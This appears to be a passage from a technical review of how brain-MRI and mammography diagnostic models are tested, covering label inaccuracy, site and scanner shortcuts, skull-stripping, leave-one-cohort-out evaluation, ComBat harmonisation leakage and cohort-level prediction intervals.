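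The ceiling of 71% applies to telling Alzheimer's disease from other dementias. Most benchmarks compare Alzheimer's patients with healthy volunteers, which is easier for both doctors and models. If 17% of the patients in such a benchmark don't have the pathology, as in the table, and every volunteer is free of it, a perfect Alzheimer's detector can reach an AUC of at most 0.92. A cruder model that reacted to any kind of brain damage could score higher, despite being worse at recognising Alzheimer's, because the misdiagnosed patients are still ill. Among the 88 in the table, 15 had frontotemporal degeneration, ten had disease of the brain's blood vessels and nine had Lewy body disease, in which a different protein builds up.

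More recent figures show somewhat better specificity. Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, examined 455 autopsies in Munich from 1993 to 2017 and found a sensitivity of 77.3% and a specificity of 89.5% for Alzheimer's disease. By the same arithmetic as before, a perfect detector would agree with the label for 86% of these people. The study favours the doctors in two ways. When a patient had received several diagnoses over the years, the researchers counted the correct one if it was among them. The comparison group also included people with conditions such as Huntington's disease, which doctors seldom confuse with Alzheimer's. But most of the diagnoses came before molecular tests were widely used, and Vöglein and colleagues expect that doctors who have those tests may do better.

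Labels are least accurate in the early stages, when a diagnosis from a scan would be most useful. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* (2023) followed 1,920 people who later had autopsies. At the first visit with very mild impairment, the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 56%. At the first visit with mild dementia, sensitivity was 86% but specificity was only 37%.

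Much of that low specificity comes from how the study counted mixed disease. It treated a plain diagnosis of Alzheimer's as wrong if the brain also had Lewy body disease, and at the mild stage this accounted for 371 of the 489 false positives. Counting Alzheimer's disease as present whether or not Lewy bodies accompany it raises the specificity to 59% and the sensitivity to 88%. Test designers also have to decide how to count mixed disease before their test has a well-defined intended solution. Mixed disease and misdiagnosis are common enough to matter. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* (2025) reports that doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, without mentioning Lewy body dementia, in 47% of 1,020 people with Lewy bodies in the outer layer of the brain.

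The ImageNet-A method builds a test set from cases that a model appears to get wrong. This concentrates labelling errors, because a correct prediction counts as a failure when the label is wrong. With labels this uncertain, the method becomes nearly useless. If a model was right about 85% of the 919 patients, regardless of whether their labels were correct, 70% of a test set made from its apparent failures would be mislabelled, and for a perfect detector the share would be 100%.

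Designers can avoid the problem by testing only on people with an autopsy or a molecular test, but autopsies are scarce. Beach and colleagues drew on more than 30 centres, which together had 1,198 people with both a recorded visit and an autopsy. People who agree to an autopsy may also differ from other patients, and the brain can change between the scan and death.

### When the dataset gives away the diagnosis

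ObjectNet could show objects outside their usual settings, such as a teapot in a bathroom. But researchers can't assign Parkinson's disease to people at random, so people who have it will always differ from those who don't in age, sex and much else. They can choose the scanner, for instance by scanning the same volunteers on several machines, but most existing datasets contain scans of each person from only one site.

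ObjectNet left out people for privacy reasons, plants because workers could not handle living things safely, and anything too large, too fragile or too rare. Its method would exclude everything in a benchmark for brain disease.

Many public brain datasets come from studies of one disease in one age group. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative recruits older people, the ABIDE collections come from autism research, and the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI) mainly enrolled people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease. Pooling such datasets to get more scans makes diagnosis correlate with dataset. In the extreme case, one dataset contributes only patients and another only healthy people. Two of the four combinations of dataset and diagnosis then have no scans, so no selection or weighting of the existing scans can produce a balanced or reversed test.

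A Canadian group assembled a Parkinson's disease database of 1,880 scans from 41 sites and 12 studies. The database is roughly balanced overall, with 867 patients and 1,013 healthy people, but OASIS, a large study of normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease, contributed only healthy people. A model that recognised OASIS scans could label them all healthy without looking for signs of Parkinson's disease, and the database has no OASIS scans from people with Parkinson's disease that would expose this shortcut.

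In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) tested how well a network could tell which site these scans came from. They trained it on 80% of the scans from each site and tested it on the rest, using three versions of every scan, all with the skull removed. The first was otherwise close to the original. In the second, software adjusted the range of brightness to match a reference brain. The third was a map of shape with no brightness information. To make it, software stretched and squeezed a standard brain to fit the person's brain and recorded the logarithm of the change in volume at each point. Zero means no change, and −0.1 means the tissue there takes up about 10% less space than in the standard brain.

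| Version of the scan | Site recognised, everyone | Site recognised, people with Parkinson's | Site recognised, healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 85% | 75% | 93% |
| Matched brightness | 85% | 77% | 92% |
| Shape only | 54% | 32% | 74% |

Matching the brightness did not change the overall result, so this common correction does not reliably hide which site a scan came from. As a control, Souza and colleagues divided the scans at random into ten artificial sites. The network then scored about 10%, no better than guessing, which rules out a flaw that would let it recognise arbitrary groups.

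The control does not show which difference between real sites made them recognisable. Scanner type and disease status both contributed significantly to recognition in all three versions, and age did so for the shape maps. A network that recognises a site from brain shape may therefore be recognising the kind of people scanned there. It may also be detecting errors the software made when fitting the standard brain. The network may have recognised sites more easily from healthy people's scans because some large contributors supplied mostly those, which gave it more examples to learn from.

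Souza and colleagues say that they did not show that a disease model uses any of these cues. Souza, Winder and colleagues, from the same group, took up that question in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*. They trained a network only to recognise Parkinson's disease, and it classified 74% of 402 test scans correctly. They then froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer to predict sex, site or scanner from the same features.

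The new layers predicted the scanner model (out of 19) with 79% accuracy and the site (out of 41) with 71%. The 75% accuracy for sex is inflated because men made up 65% of the test group, and the layer recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women. Its balanced accuracy was 69%.

These probes show only what the features encode, and site is easy to read even from raw brain scans and untrained networks. To find out whether the network's diagnosis depended on site, the researchers used mediation analysis. They first measured how strongly the true diagnosis predicted the network's diagnosis. They then added the site that the probe had predicted for each scan, and checked how much of the relationship ran through that prediction (the indirect effect) and how much remained without it (the direct effect).

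| Suspected cue | Direct effect | Indirect effect | 95% interval for indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 1.490 | 1.499 | 1.118 to 2.002 |
| Scanner | 2.003 | 0.728 | 0.460 to 1.138 |

The predicted site mediated about half of the relationship, and the predicted scanner mediated about a quarter. The researchers left sex out of the analysis because it was not significantly related to Parkinson's disease in this database.

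This is suggestive, but a model with no shortcut could produce the same pattern, because the predicted site and the predicted diagnosis come from the same features. Suppose the network uses only real signs of Parkinson's disease. A brain without those signs is more likely to come from OASIS, where everybody was healthy, so the site probe will learn to associate the absence of disease with OASIS. The predicted site then contains information about the diagnosis, which the analysis counts as an indirect effect. Cleaner tests would compare patients with healthy people inside each site, or vary how many patients each site contributes, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia. Neither is possible for OASIS in this database.

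The same gap limits remedies such as training a network to ignore the scanner. Souza and colleagues considered this method but say its use with their data is limited because it needs both patients and healthy people from each scanner or, failing that, a healthy group scanned on every scanner. When scanner and disease are correlated, training a network to discard information about the scanner can also remove information about the disease.

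### Faint signs, ageing and movement

The two Parkinson's studies used the same database and the same basic network design. The site was much easier to detect from a scan than the disease. The network identified which of 41 sites a scan came from with 85% accuracy, but it chose between only two diagnoses with 74% accuracy.

Out-of-distribution tests are harder to interpret when a disease changes a scan only slightly. Suppose a disease lowers some brain measurement by one standard deviation, and a model labels everyone below the midpoint between the healthy and patient averages as diseased. It will correctly classify 69% of patients and 69% of healthy people. If a new scanner then lowers every measurement by half a standard deviation, sensitivity rises to 84% and specificity falls to 50%. If the disease had instead lowered the measurement by six standard deviations, making the two groups as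 easy to distinguish as photographs of chairs and teapots, the same scanner would have reduced specificity only from 99.9% to 99.4%. The model uses a real sign of disease in both cases, but the large drop in specificity in the first could be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut.

A brain-scan version of ImageNet-C would face a similar difficulty with noise and blur. Anyone can confirm that a chair is still visible in a blurred photograph, but a radiologist may be unable to tell whether blur has hidden a sign of disease that was already hard to see.

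Ageing and dementia both shrink the brain and enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside it. Souza and colleagues' heat maps for the network that recognised sites from shape highlighted the ventricles and the grooves in the brain's surface. These structures are among those that change most with age, and software also has trouble aligning them. Disease, age and alignment errors can therefore all affect the same part of the image. Matching patients and healthy people by age prevents a model from gaining much by estimating age, but a healthy person of 85 may still have a smaller brain than a patient of 65.

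Head movement is another possible cue. Parkinson's disease often causes a tremor, and people with dementia may find it hard to lie still for several minutes. If patients' scans are more often blurred, a model can use the blur to identify them. Matching by age, sex and scanner would not remove this cue, because the disease itself causes it. But the blur is not a feature of the brain, and a model that relied on it would misclassify a restless healthy person or a patient who kept still. Photographs of household objects don't have this problem, because the objects don't move.

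Image quality can also reveal which site a scan came from. In a map of features from the Parkinson's network, Souza and colleagues saw a small, separate cluster of scans. They suggest poor image quality may explain the cluster, because scans from one contributing study, BIOCOG, contained ring-shaped artefacts.

### Brain outline as a shortcut or as shrinkage

Preparing brain scans for a network can itself add cues. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* tested this on 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people. The two groups had a similar mix of sexes and average ages of 75.3 and 75.1. The researchers aligned every scan to a standard brain and made one version with the skull and one without it. They also converted each version to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removes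 the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves mainly shape. They trained small networks separately on each of the eight resulting kinds of image, with up to 30 runs per kind.

| Image | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

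Removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten points, and without the skull, black-and-white images did about as well as greyscale ones. Fewer than 10% of the McNemar's tests comparing each skull-free black-and-white version with the greyscale one were significant. On its own, this is weak evidence of equality, because each test set contained only about 54 people. But the average accuracies over many training runs were also within four points of each other, so tissue contrast can't have contributed much.

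The study's evidence for a shortcut comes partly from its heat maps. For the skull-free images, these were brightest along the edge of the brain, where the software had cut. Accuracy was still 78% at the low threshold, which keeps most of the tissue and so preserves little besides the outline. The heat maps at this threshold were also the most similar overall to those for greyscale. On this reading, the software creates an artificial high-contrast border, which the network relies on instead of the tissue.

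The outline may instead be informative because the brain has shrunk. Loss of brain volume is an established marker of Alzheimer's disease, as the researchers note, and they chose the thresholds to keep meaningful patterns of shrinkage in the images. Aligning each scan to a standard brain reduces differences in shape but does not fully correct for this loss. A network that measures the remaining differences may be using a real sign of the disease, which the skull-free image makes easier to see.

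One result in the table supports this alternative. At the high threshold, accuracy was 78% on images that still included the skull, so high accuracy did not require the artificial border created when software cuts around the brain. These images show the ventricles clearly, and the networks trained on them also used features of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The ten-point gain from removing the skull also has a less worrying explanation. The researchers had sized their network for the skull-free greyscale images, and a small network with limited data may have struggled to ignore the skull.

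The experiments show that the networks relied on shape more than on tissue contrast, but not that they used a shortcut, which would depend on an accidental cue. Shrinkage is not accidental, though the exact line along which a program cuts around the brain may be. One program made all the masks in the study, and if it cuts more tightly around some brains than others for reasons unrelated to shrinkage, a network could learn to use that difference too.

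Two further tests could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give a trained network the same scans with the skull removed by a different program or by hand. Nothing else would change, so a large change in the network's answers would show that it depends on how the skull is removed. If the answers stayed the same, researchers could test the network on people whose brains had shrunk from another disease, confirmed by autopsy. If it labelled most of them as Alzheimer's patients, it would be measuring real shrinkage but not recognising Alzheimer's disease.

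## What training and testing on many cohorts achieves

Using scans from many cohorts improves the tests of brain-imaging models more reliably than it improves the models. Researchers can't choose which people in a dataset have a disease, but they can gather scans from many cohorts and check whether a model works on a cohort it wasn't trained on. They can also train on many cohorts, in the hope that no single scanner or recruitment pattern will predict the disease well enough for the model to rely on it.

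### Leave-one-cohort-out testing

In leave-one-cohort-out testing, researchers train a model on all cohorts but one and test it on the remaining one. They repeat this until every cohort has been the test set once. In each round, they also have to redo every other step that learns from data, such as choosing the network's settings, without using the left-out cohort.

A random split of the pooled scans puts every cohort in both the training and the test set. If prevalence differs between cohorts, a model can raise its score by recognising where a scan came from, as Zech and colleagues' networks did with hospitals. Holding out a whole cohort for testing removes this advantage, because the model cannot learn that cohort's prevalence from the training data.

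*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a case in which the worse model had the higher pooled score. The researchers trained a cancer detector on two datasets, WUSTL and OPTIMAM. They then retrained it with cancers and non-cancers sampled equally from both, so that the dataset an image came from no longer predicted cancer. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training | WUSTL | OPTIMAM | Both pooled |
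|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Balanced | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |

The balanced model was better on each individual dataset but looked worse on the pooled test. A probe's AUC for distinguishing the datasets using the model's features fell from 0.872 to 0.692.

Brain cohorts are easy to recognise even from a short list of measurements. In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) pooled scans of 35,320 people from 17 studies and used software to reduce each scan to 55 volumes and 70 thicknesses of brain regions. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the study that a healthy person's scan came from. To keep the two largest studies from dominating, they used only about 1,500 people from each.

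The classifier correctly identified which study a scan came from 71.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for guessing. A classifier given only age and sex reached 37.9%, so differences between the studies' participants explain some of the result. The rest could come from scanners or from less obvious differences in recruitment. The classifier often confused studies with similar participants, but it rarely confused the Human Connectome Project, which scanned everybody at one site under strict rules, with any other study.

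Leave-one-cohort-out testing still misses shortcuts that work in every cohort, such as blur from patients' head movements. The left-out cohort also has to contain both patients and healthy people, because a cohort of healthy volunteers can show only how many false alarms the model produces.

### What varied training data adds

Pooling more cohorts usually adds scans as well as variety. Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, separated the two by training every version of their network on 1,568 scans. They started with scans from ADNI, the North American Alzheimer's study. Whenever they added a scan from another cohort, they removed an ADNI scan with the same rating.

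The network had to rate shrinkage in and around the hippocampus on a scale from 0 to 4 that memory clinics use. One neuroradiologist had rated all 3,117 scans without knowing the person's age or sex, so a drop in agreement at a new clinic can't be due to a change of rater. The researchers measured agreement between the network and the neuroradiologist with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average gap between the two ratings) / (average gap expected by chance).

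Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Two radiologists typically reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Each row of the table compares a network trained only on ADNI with one also trained on the other available cohorts, excluding that row's cohort. AddNeuroMed is a European research cohort with scans designed to match ADNI's, and MemClin comes from a Swedish memory clinic. C1 and C2 are two clinics in a European consortium that studies dementia with Lewy bodies. Training excluded scans from both clinics, but scans from the consortium's other sites were available.

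| Test cohort | Scans | Kappa, ADNI only | Kappa, varied training | Squared error, ADNI only | Squared error, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddNeuroMed | 122 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MemClin | 384 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Clinic C1 | 101 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Clinic C2 | 165 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Varied training helped a lot at an unusual clinic and slightly reduced agreement at familiar ones. It made the model work at C1, where tissue brightness visibly differed from ADNI's and the ADNI-only network consistently rated scans too low. It helped slightly at MemClin. At C2, where the ADNI-only network already worked, agreement fell slightly. Agreement fell more on AddNeuroMed, probably because the varied training set contained fewer of the ADNI scans that AddNeuroMed's resemble. On ADNI scans, kappa stayed at 0.70.

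Which cohorts the researchers added mattered more than how many they added. Adding AddNeuroMed barely changed kappa for C1, from 0.34 to 0.33, whereas adding MemClin alone raised it to 0.51.

Mårtensson and colleagues also had scans of 12 people, each scanned twice on three scanners in one day. The network with varied training rated many of them slightly less consistently than the ADNI-only network, so its better agreement at new clinics evidently didn't depend on its ratings being unaffected by the scanner. The study used a single network design, and its label was a rating of visible shrinkage, which is easier to define than a diagnosis.

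*Mammo-FM* (2025), which presents a breast-imaging foundation model, reports a larger benefit. In its tests, pretraining on mammograms from four American institutions gave AUCs for cancer 13 to 15% higher on two outside datasets than pretraining on mammograms from one institution. A single institution would normally supply fewer images, however, so the gain may reflect the amount of data as well as its variety.

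A model can also improve at new hospitals without additional training cohorts. In *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer's disease*, Song, Yi and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 3,957 scans from one hospital in Seoul, all made with the same 3-tesla Philips protocol. They changed the network or its training in four steps and tested every version on 739 people from ADNI.

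| Version | AUC on ADNI |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.83 |
| Process each of three brain slices separately | 0.89 |
| Also rescale each image's internal features to remove its own contrast | 0.93 |
| Also train on blends of two scans | 0.94 |
| Also favour solutions that tolerate small changes in the network's weights | 0.94 |

An i.i.d. test would have barely shown these gains. The first change raised the average AUC in Seoul by only 0.009, and the later ones by less, although the first two together added 0.10 on ADNI. Song and colleagues didn't train on several cohorts, so we can't tell from their results whether varied data would have helped further. A developer who used the ADNI scores to choose among the five versions would need another cohort for the final test.

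### From one study to another

Leaving out one cohort still lets the model learn from all the others. Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, set a harder test by training on one study and testing on another. They did this for Alzheimer's disease (2,095 people in five studies), schizophrenia (1,019 in five) and brain age, a person's age estimated mainly from a brain scan (11,601 in ten).

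Some failures came from differences in age range rather than from shortcuts. A model trained on the CARDIA study misestimated the ages of people in another study, WHIMS, by an average of 15.9 years, compared with 2.7 years for a model trained on WHIMS. The oldest person in CARDIA was 61 and the youngest in WHIMS was 64, so the CARDIA model's training data included no brains as old as those it was tested on.

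The severity of illness may also affect the results. Models did especially well on the Chinese schizophrenia cohort, and Wang and colleagues suggest that patients there may be more severely ill by the time they go to hospital.

They tried eight published methods for adapting a model to a new group. Some of these train the network to produce features that look the same in every group. On Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, none was significantly better than ordinary training on the original group.

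Adding labelled people from the new group worked better. Their method minimises

(1 − α) · (average loss in the original group) + α · (average loss in the new group),

where the loss is the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. If the original group has 1,000 people, the new one contributes 50 and α is 0.2, then each new person counts five times as much as each original one. With labels for 10% of the new group, the AUC exceeded 0.95 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.7 for schizophrenia in every group. Labelling 20% was not significantly better.

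The figure for Alzheimer's disease is weak evidence of how well the models can diagnose it from brain scans, because they also received scores from cognitive tests, which doctors use to make the diagnosis. Once a model has trained on some of a cohort's labels, testing it on the rest of the cohort measures how it would do at a hospital that first labels some of its own cases, not at an entirely new hospital.

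### What a pooled average hides

A pooled average can hide a model's poor performance on one cohort, just as it can hide poor performance on a subgroup. If a model correctly classifies 85% of 9,000 people in nine large cohorts but only 55% of 200 people in a tenth, its pooled accuracy is still 84%.

*Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* reports that combining datasets improved overall performance but left large disparities for under-represented groups, such as women with extreme breast densities. Adapting the models to each dataset reduced the disparities but often lowered performance. Training methods designed for fairness gave more even results.

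Germani and colleagues followed this with a 2026 paper on how combining datasets can mask "shortcut-like" behaviour. According to Luu and Tuchinov, the group trained classifiers on frozen features from ten mammography datasets together. The classifiers failed in different ways on different datasets, with unequal error rates, confidence and calibration. The term "shortcut-like" is suitably cautious, because such failures can have other causes besides shortcuts.

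### Why brain features fail on a new dataset

Luu and Tuchinov investigated whether such failures happen because a model encodes which dataset a scan came from. They took 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets, with at most about 300 from each. The datasets cover tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy people. The researchers computed eight representations of each scan, seven from neural networks (six pretrained and one untrained) and one made of 26 simple image statistics.

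They then trained a linear probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the 17th. The probe had to identify each scan's sequence (T1, T1 with contrast agent, T2 or FLAIR), which is the pattern of pulses and timings that determines which tissues look bright. Disease would have been a more useful label, but few of the datasets share a disease label.

The table gives balanced accuracies. The sequence results are averages over the ten datasets that contain more than one sequence, and guessing would score 0.25. The "after removal" column gives the best result any of four methods achieved after removing the dataset signal.

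| Representation | Dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset | New dataset, after removal | Direction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics, untrained network and two older networks | 0.91–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.44–0.49 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.11–0.21 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
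| 3DINO | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

A probe trained and tested within one dataset recognised the sequence well from every representation, so all eight contained that information. But on a new dataset, the probe's accuracy was only 0.44 to 0.55 for six of them. The two exceptions, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, had been pretrained on scans of many organs, but their accuracy still fell by about 0.25.

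Encoding which dataset a scan came from doesn't explain the poor transfer. 3DINO's features were the most predictive of the dataset and also transferred best, while BrainIAC's were the least predictive and transferred poorly.

Another possible cause is a constant offset in each dataset's features. Suppose a network has two features. In the training data, T1 scans average (3, 1) and T2 scans average (1, 1), so the probe classifies a scan as T1 when the first feature is above 2. If a new scanner adds 10 to the first feature, the averages become (13, 1) and (11, 1), and the probe classifies every scan as T1. Subtracting each dataset's own average from its features fixes this. But if the new dataset's averages are (2, 2) for T1 and (2, 0) for T2, subtracting the average doesn't help, because the sequences differ only in the second feature and the probe uses only the first.

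Luu and Tuchinov therefore subtracted each dataset's average and retrained the probe. If a shift were the cause, accuracy should have recovered. They tried both the ordinary average and one that gave every sequence equal weight, in case the mix of sequences distorted the first. Neither made a significant difference for any representation.

They measured the remaining explanation, that the sequences differ along different directions in each dataset, with a consistency score. Let μ(*d*, *m*) be the average features of sequence *m* in dataset *d*, and let *c*(*d*) be the average of these over the dataset's sequences. The offset

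*o*(*d*, *m*) = μ(*d*, *m*) − *c*(*d*)

describes how a sequence differs from the rest of its own dataset, wherever that dataset lies. For a left-out dataset *h*, the score is

*C*(*h*) = average over *m* of cos[*o*(*h*, *m*), *ō*(*m*)],

where *ō*(*m*) is the average offset of sequence *m* in the training datasets, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the shifted dataset scores 1 and the other scores 0.

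The probe transferred better to datasets with higher consistency (a rank correlation of 0.60). Part of this correlation follows from how consistency is defined, since the score uses the left-out dataset's labels. A version calculated only from the training datasets still ranked the representations roughly in order of transfer (0.69, p = 0.02), although this correlation is based on only 11 points, three of them control versions of the networks. High consistency isn't enough by itself. BrainIAC scored 0.46, but its offsets were small compared with the variation among scans of the same sequence.

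### Removing the dataset signal

Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods of deleting the dataset signal on all eight representations. None of the 32 combinations significantly improved transfer, and seven made it significantly worse. If the dataset signal were what harmed transfer, deleting it should have helped.

One method, LEACE, deletes the directions that allow a linear classifier to predict the dataset. Across the seven networks, it reduced accuracy in identifying the dataset from at least 0.84 to at most 0.26. But accuracy in identifying the sequence also fell by 0.14 to 0.24, even within the datasets used for training, whereas deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 0.05. Luu and Tuchinov conclude that when the differences between sequences vary by dataset, the directions that identify the dataset also contain information about the sequence.

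The mix of datasets may have added to this loss. Six of the 17 contain only T1 scans and one contains only FLAIR scans, so the datasets' average features differ partly because of the sequence. A method that removes differences between dataset averages would remove some sequence information even if it were encoded in the same way in every dataset.

Changing the preprocessing helped more than any of the removal methods. Scaling image brightness by percentiles instead of by mean and standard deviation raised the score of MedicalNet, one of the older networks, from 0.44 to 0.60 on new datasets. The opposite change lowered 3DINO's score from 0.72 to 0.62. Comparisons between pretrained models therefore depend partly on how each model's input is prepared.

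The researchers repeated the analysis for sex, using 2,186 scans from ten datasets. Accuracy on new datasets ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, where chance is 0.50. A shift was part of the problem here, since subtracting averages raised accuracy for simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.61, and a method that also matches how features vary together raised it to 0.65.

None of these experiments tested diagnosis. They show that a frozen representation can contain an easy property without making it usable on a new dataset. Signs of disease are usually fainter than the sequence and might transfer worse, but these results don't measure the size of that effect. Choosing 3DINO for diagnosis on this evidence would also be risky, because its advantage had already disappeared for predicting sex, where it scored 0.65.

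In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease on 17,076 routine scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. The training also aimed to keep information about 11 other variables, including age, sex and scanner settings, out of the features the networks used. One part of the network tried to predict these variables from the features, while the other learned to produce features that prevented this. After training, predictions of all 11 were close to chance.

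On 3,948 test scans with patients and controls matched for age, accuracy was 57.9% both with and without the method, where guessing would give about 50%. A gain appeared only after the researchers dropped the scans on which the ten networks in each group did not strongly agree. Accuracy was then 79.2% on the 706 scans left with the method and 68.4% on the 1,238 left without it. The gain may therefore have come partly from testing on fewer and easier scans. Comparing both groups of networks on their 706 most confident answers would be fairer.

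### ComBat and leakage from the test data

Brain researchers often apply harmonisation to measurements before training a model. ComBat, a method first developed for genetic data, assumes that a measurement *y* from a person at a given site follows

*y* = α + *x*β + γ + δε.

Here α is the overall average, and *x*β is the effect of known characteristics such as age. The site adds a constant γ and multiplies the person's remaining variation, ε, by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and replaces each measurement with

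*y*′ = (*y* − α − *x*β − γ) / δ + α + *x*β.

For small sites, it makes the estimates of γ and δ more stable by combining information from many measurements, such as the thicknesses of different brain regions.

Wachinger and colleagues found that harmonisation reduced the information about the dataset but warn that it can easily remove relevant information about the person. Suppose two cohorts of equal size use identical scanners, and a disease lowers a measurement by one standard deviation. If 20% of the first cohort and 80% of the second have the disease, their averages differ by 0.6 standard deviations. Unless ComBat is given the diagnoses, it treats the whole difference as a site effect and moves each cohort 0.3 standard deviations towards the other. Before harmonisation, a cutoff midway between the averages for patients and healthy people detects 69% of patients in each cohort. Afterwards,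 the same cutoff detects 79% in the first and 58% in the second.

Researchers can prevent this by including the diagnosis in *x*, so that ComBat preserves its effect. This is reasonable for training data. But if they harmonise all the data before splitting it, the test labels influence the test measurements.

In an extreme example, a measurement carries no information about the disease in the test cohort, where patients and healthy people have the same average. Half the people in that cohort have the disease, and the measurement's standard deviation is twice as large as elsewhere. In the other cohorts, which are much larger, the disease lowers the measurement by one standard deviation. For each test patient, ComBat subtracts the expected effect of −1, divides the remainder by about 2.06, and adds the full −1 back. (The divisor is slightly above 2 because subtracting an effect that isn't there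 increases the variation.) The subtraction and division together add about 0.49, so patients end up about 0.51 lower than healthy people. The measurement's AUC in the test cohort rises from 0.50 to about 0.65 solely because ComBat used the labels.

Harmonising without the test labels avoids this leak but can still make a test too optimistic. To estimate γ and δ for a new hospital, ComBat needs a batch of that hospital's scans, and each patient's result then depends on who else is in the batch. The test is fair only if the hospital would collect such a batch first. A stricter test estimates the site's effects from separate scans, for example of healthy people there, and leaves those people out of the results. In each round, Luu and Tuchinov fitted all but one of their removal methods on the training datasets alone, and the remaining method also used unlabelled features from the left-out dataset.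 They note that in Rahbar's study of autism scans, ComBat gave no significant gain at left-out sites either.

### The cohort as the unit of evidence

A hospital considering a model is in effect one more cohort. The number of patients in earlier tests is a poor guide to how precisely those tests predict the model's accuracy there. If a model is correct for 80% of 10,000 patients from five cohorts, the usual margin of error is 0.8 percentage points, but that margin applies only to further patients from the same five cohorts.

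For a new cohort, researchers can treat each cohort's accuracy as one observation. If *k* cohorts have an average accuracy *x̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the 95% prediction interval for the next one is

*x̄* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*k*),

where *t* is the 97.5th percentile of Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root represents variation between cohorts, and 1/*k* represents uncertainty about the average. The table assumes an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

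| Cohorts | Margin for the average | Margin for a new cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.15 | ±0.30 |
| 5 | ±0.07 | ±0.18 |
| 10 | ±0.04 | ±0.14 |
| 17 | ±0.03 | ±0.13 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±0.12 |

With five cohorts, the model's accuracy at the next hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. Using 17 cohorts narrows that range considerably, but adding more after that does little. To narrow it further, developers have to make the model's accuracy vary less between cohorts.

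The formula assumes that the new cohort comes from the same population of cohorts as the old ones, so a set of research studies with matched scanners is a poor basis for predicting results at an ordinary clinic. It also assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed, and a single bad cohort can violate that assumption. The ADNI-only network of Mårtensson and colleagues had kappas of 0.72, 0.65, 0.34 and 0.67 in the four cohorts in the table above. From these, the formula predicts a kappa between −0.02 and 1.21 in a fifth cohort, although kappa can't exceed 1. The range is too wide to be useful because there are only four cohorts and the network failed in one of them.

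The results should also be independent, but in leave-one-cohort-out testing they never fully are, because the models share training data. With five cohorts, any two models share three of their four training cohorts. Some cohorts are also related. Luu and Tuchinov's 17 datasets include two from the OASIS programme and three from one tumour-imaging competition, so they amount to fewer than 17 independent observations. Leaving related datasets out together makes the test more realistic.

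Chance differences between patients also increase *s*. If every cohort has 100 patients and the accuracy is about 0.80, they alone produce a standard deviation of 0.04. An observed *s* of 0.06 then corresponds to a true standard deviation between cohorts of about √(0.06² − 0.04²) = 0.045. The interval in the table predicts the accuracy measured on a new cohort of similar size, which varies more than the model's true accuracy there.

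Comparisons between two models need several cohorts too. If one model beats the other in all five cohorts, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06, so this test can't produce a significant result with five cohorts, however many patients they contain. If one model wins in all ten of ten cohorts, p = 0.002. In Luu and Tuchinov's study, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D each beat the untrained network on all ten multi-sequence datasets, which makes that advantage one of the study's firmer results.

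Individual results are still needed alongside averages and intervals. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports a test, across 32 institutions, of programs that outline brain tumours. The programs worked well on average, but the worst cases revealed failures specific to certain data. Those failures would matter to a hospital with similar scanners or patients.

The number *k* includes only cohorts that can test the disease in question. Of the 17 studies that Wachinger and colleagues pooled, three focused on Alzheimer's disease, so the 35,320 people supply about three results for that diagnosis. With the figures assumed above, the margin for a new cohort would be ±0.30. Only one study focused on Parkinson's disease, and holding it out would leave no dedicated Parkinson's cohort to train on.

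## What pooled data cannot supply, and designs that can

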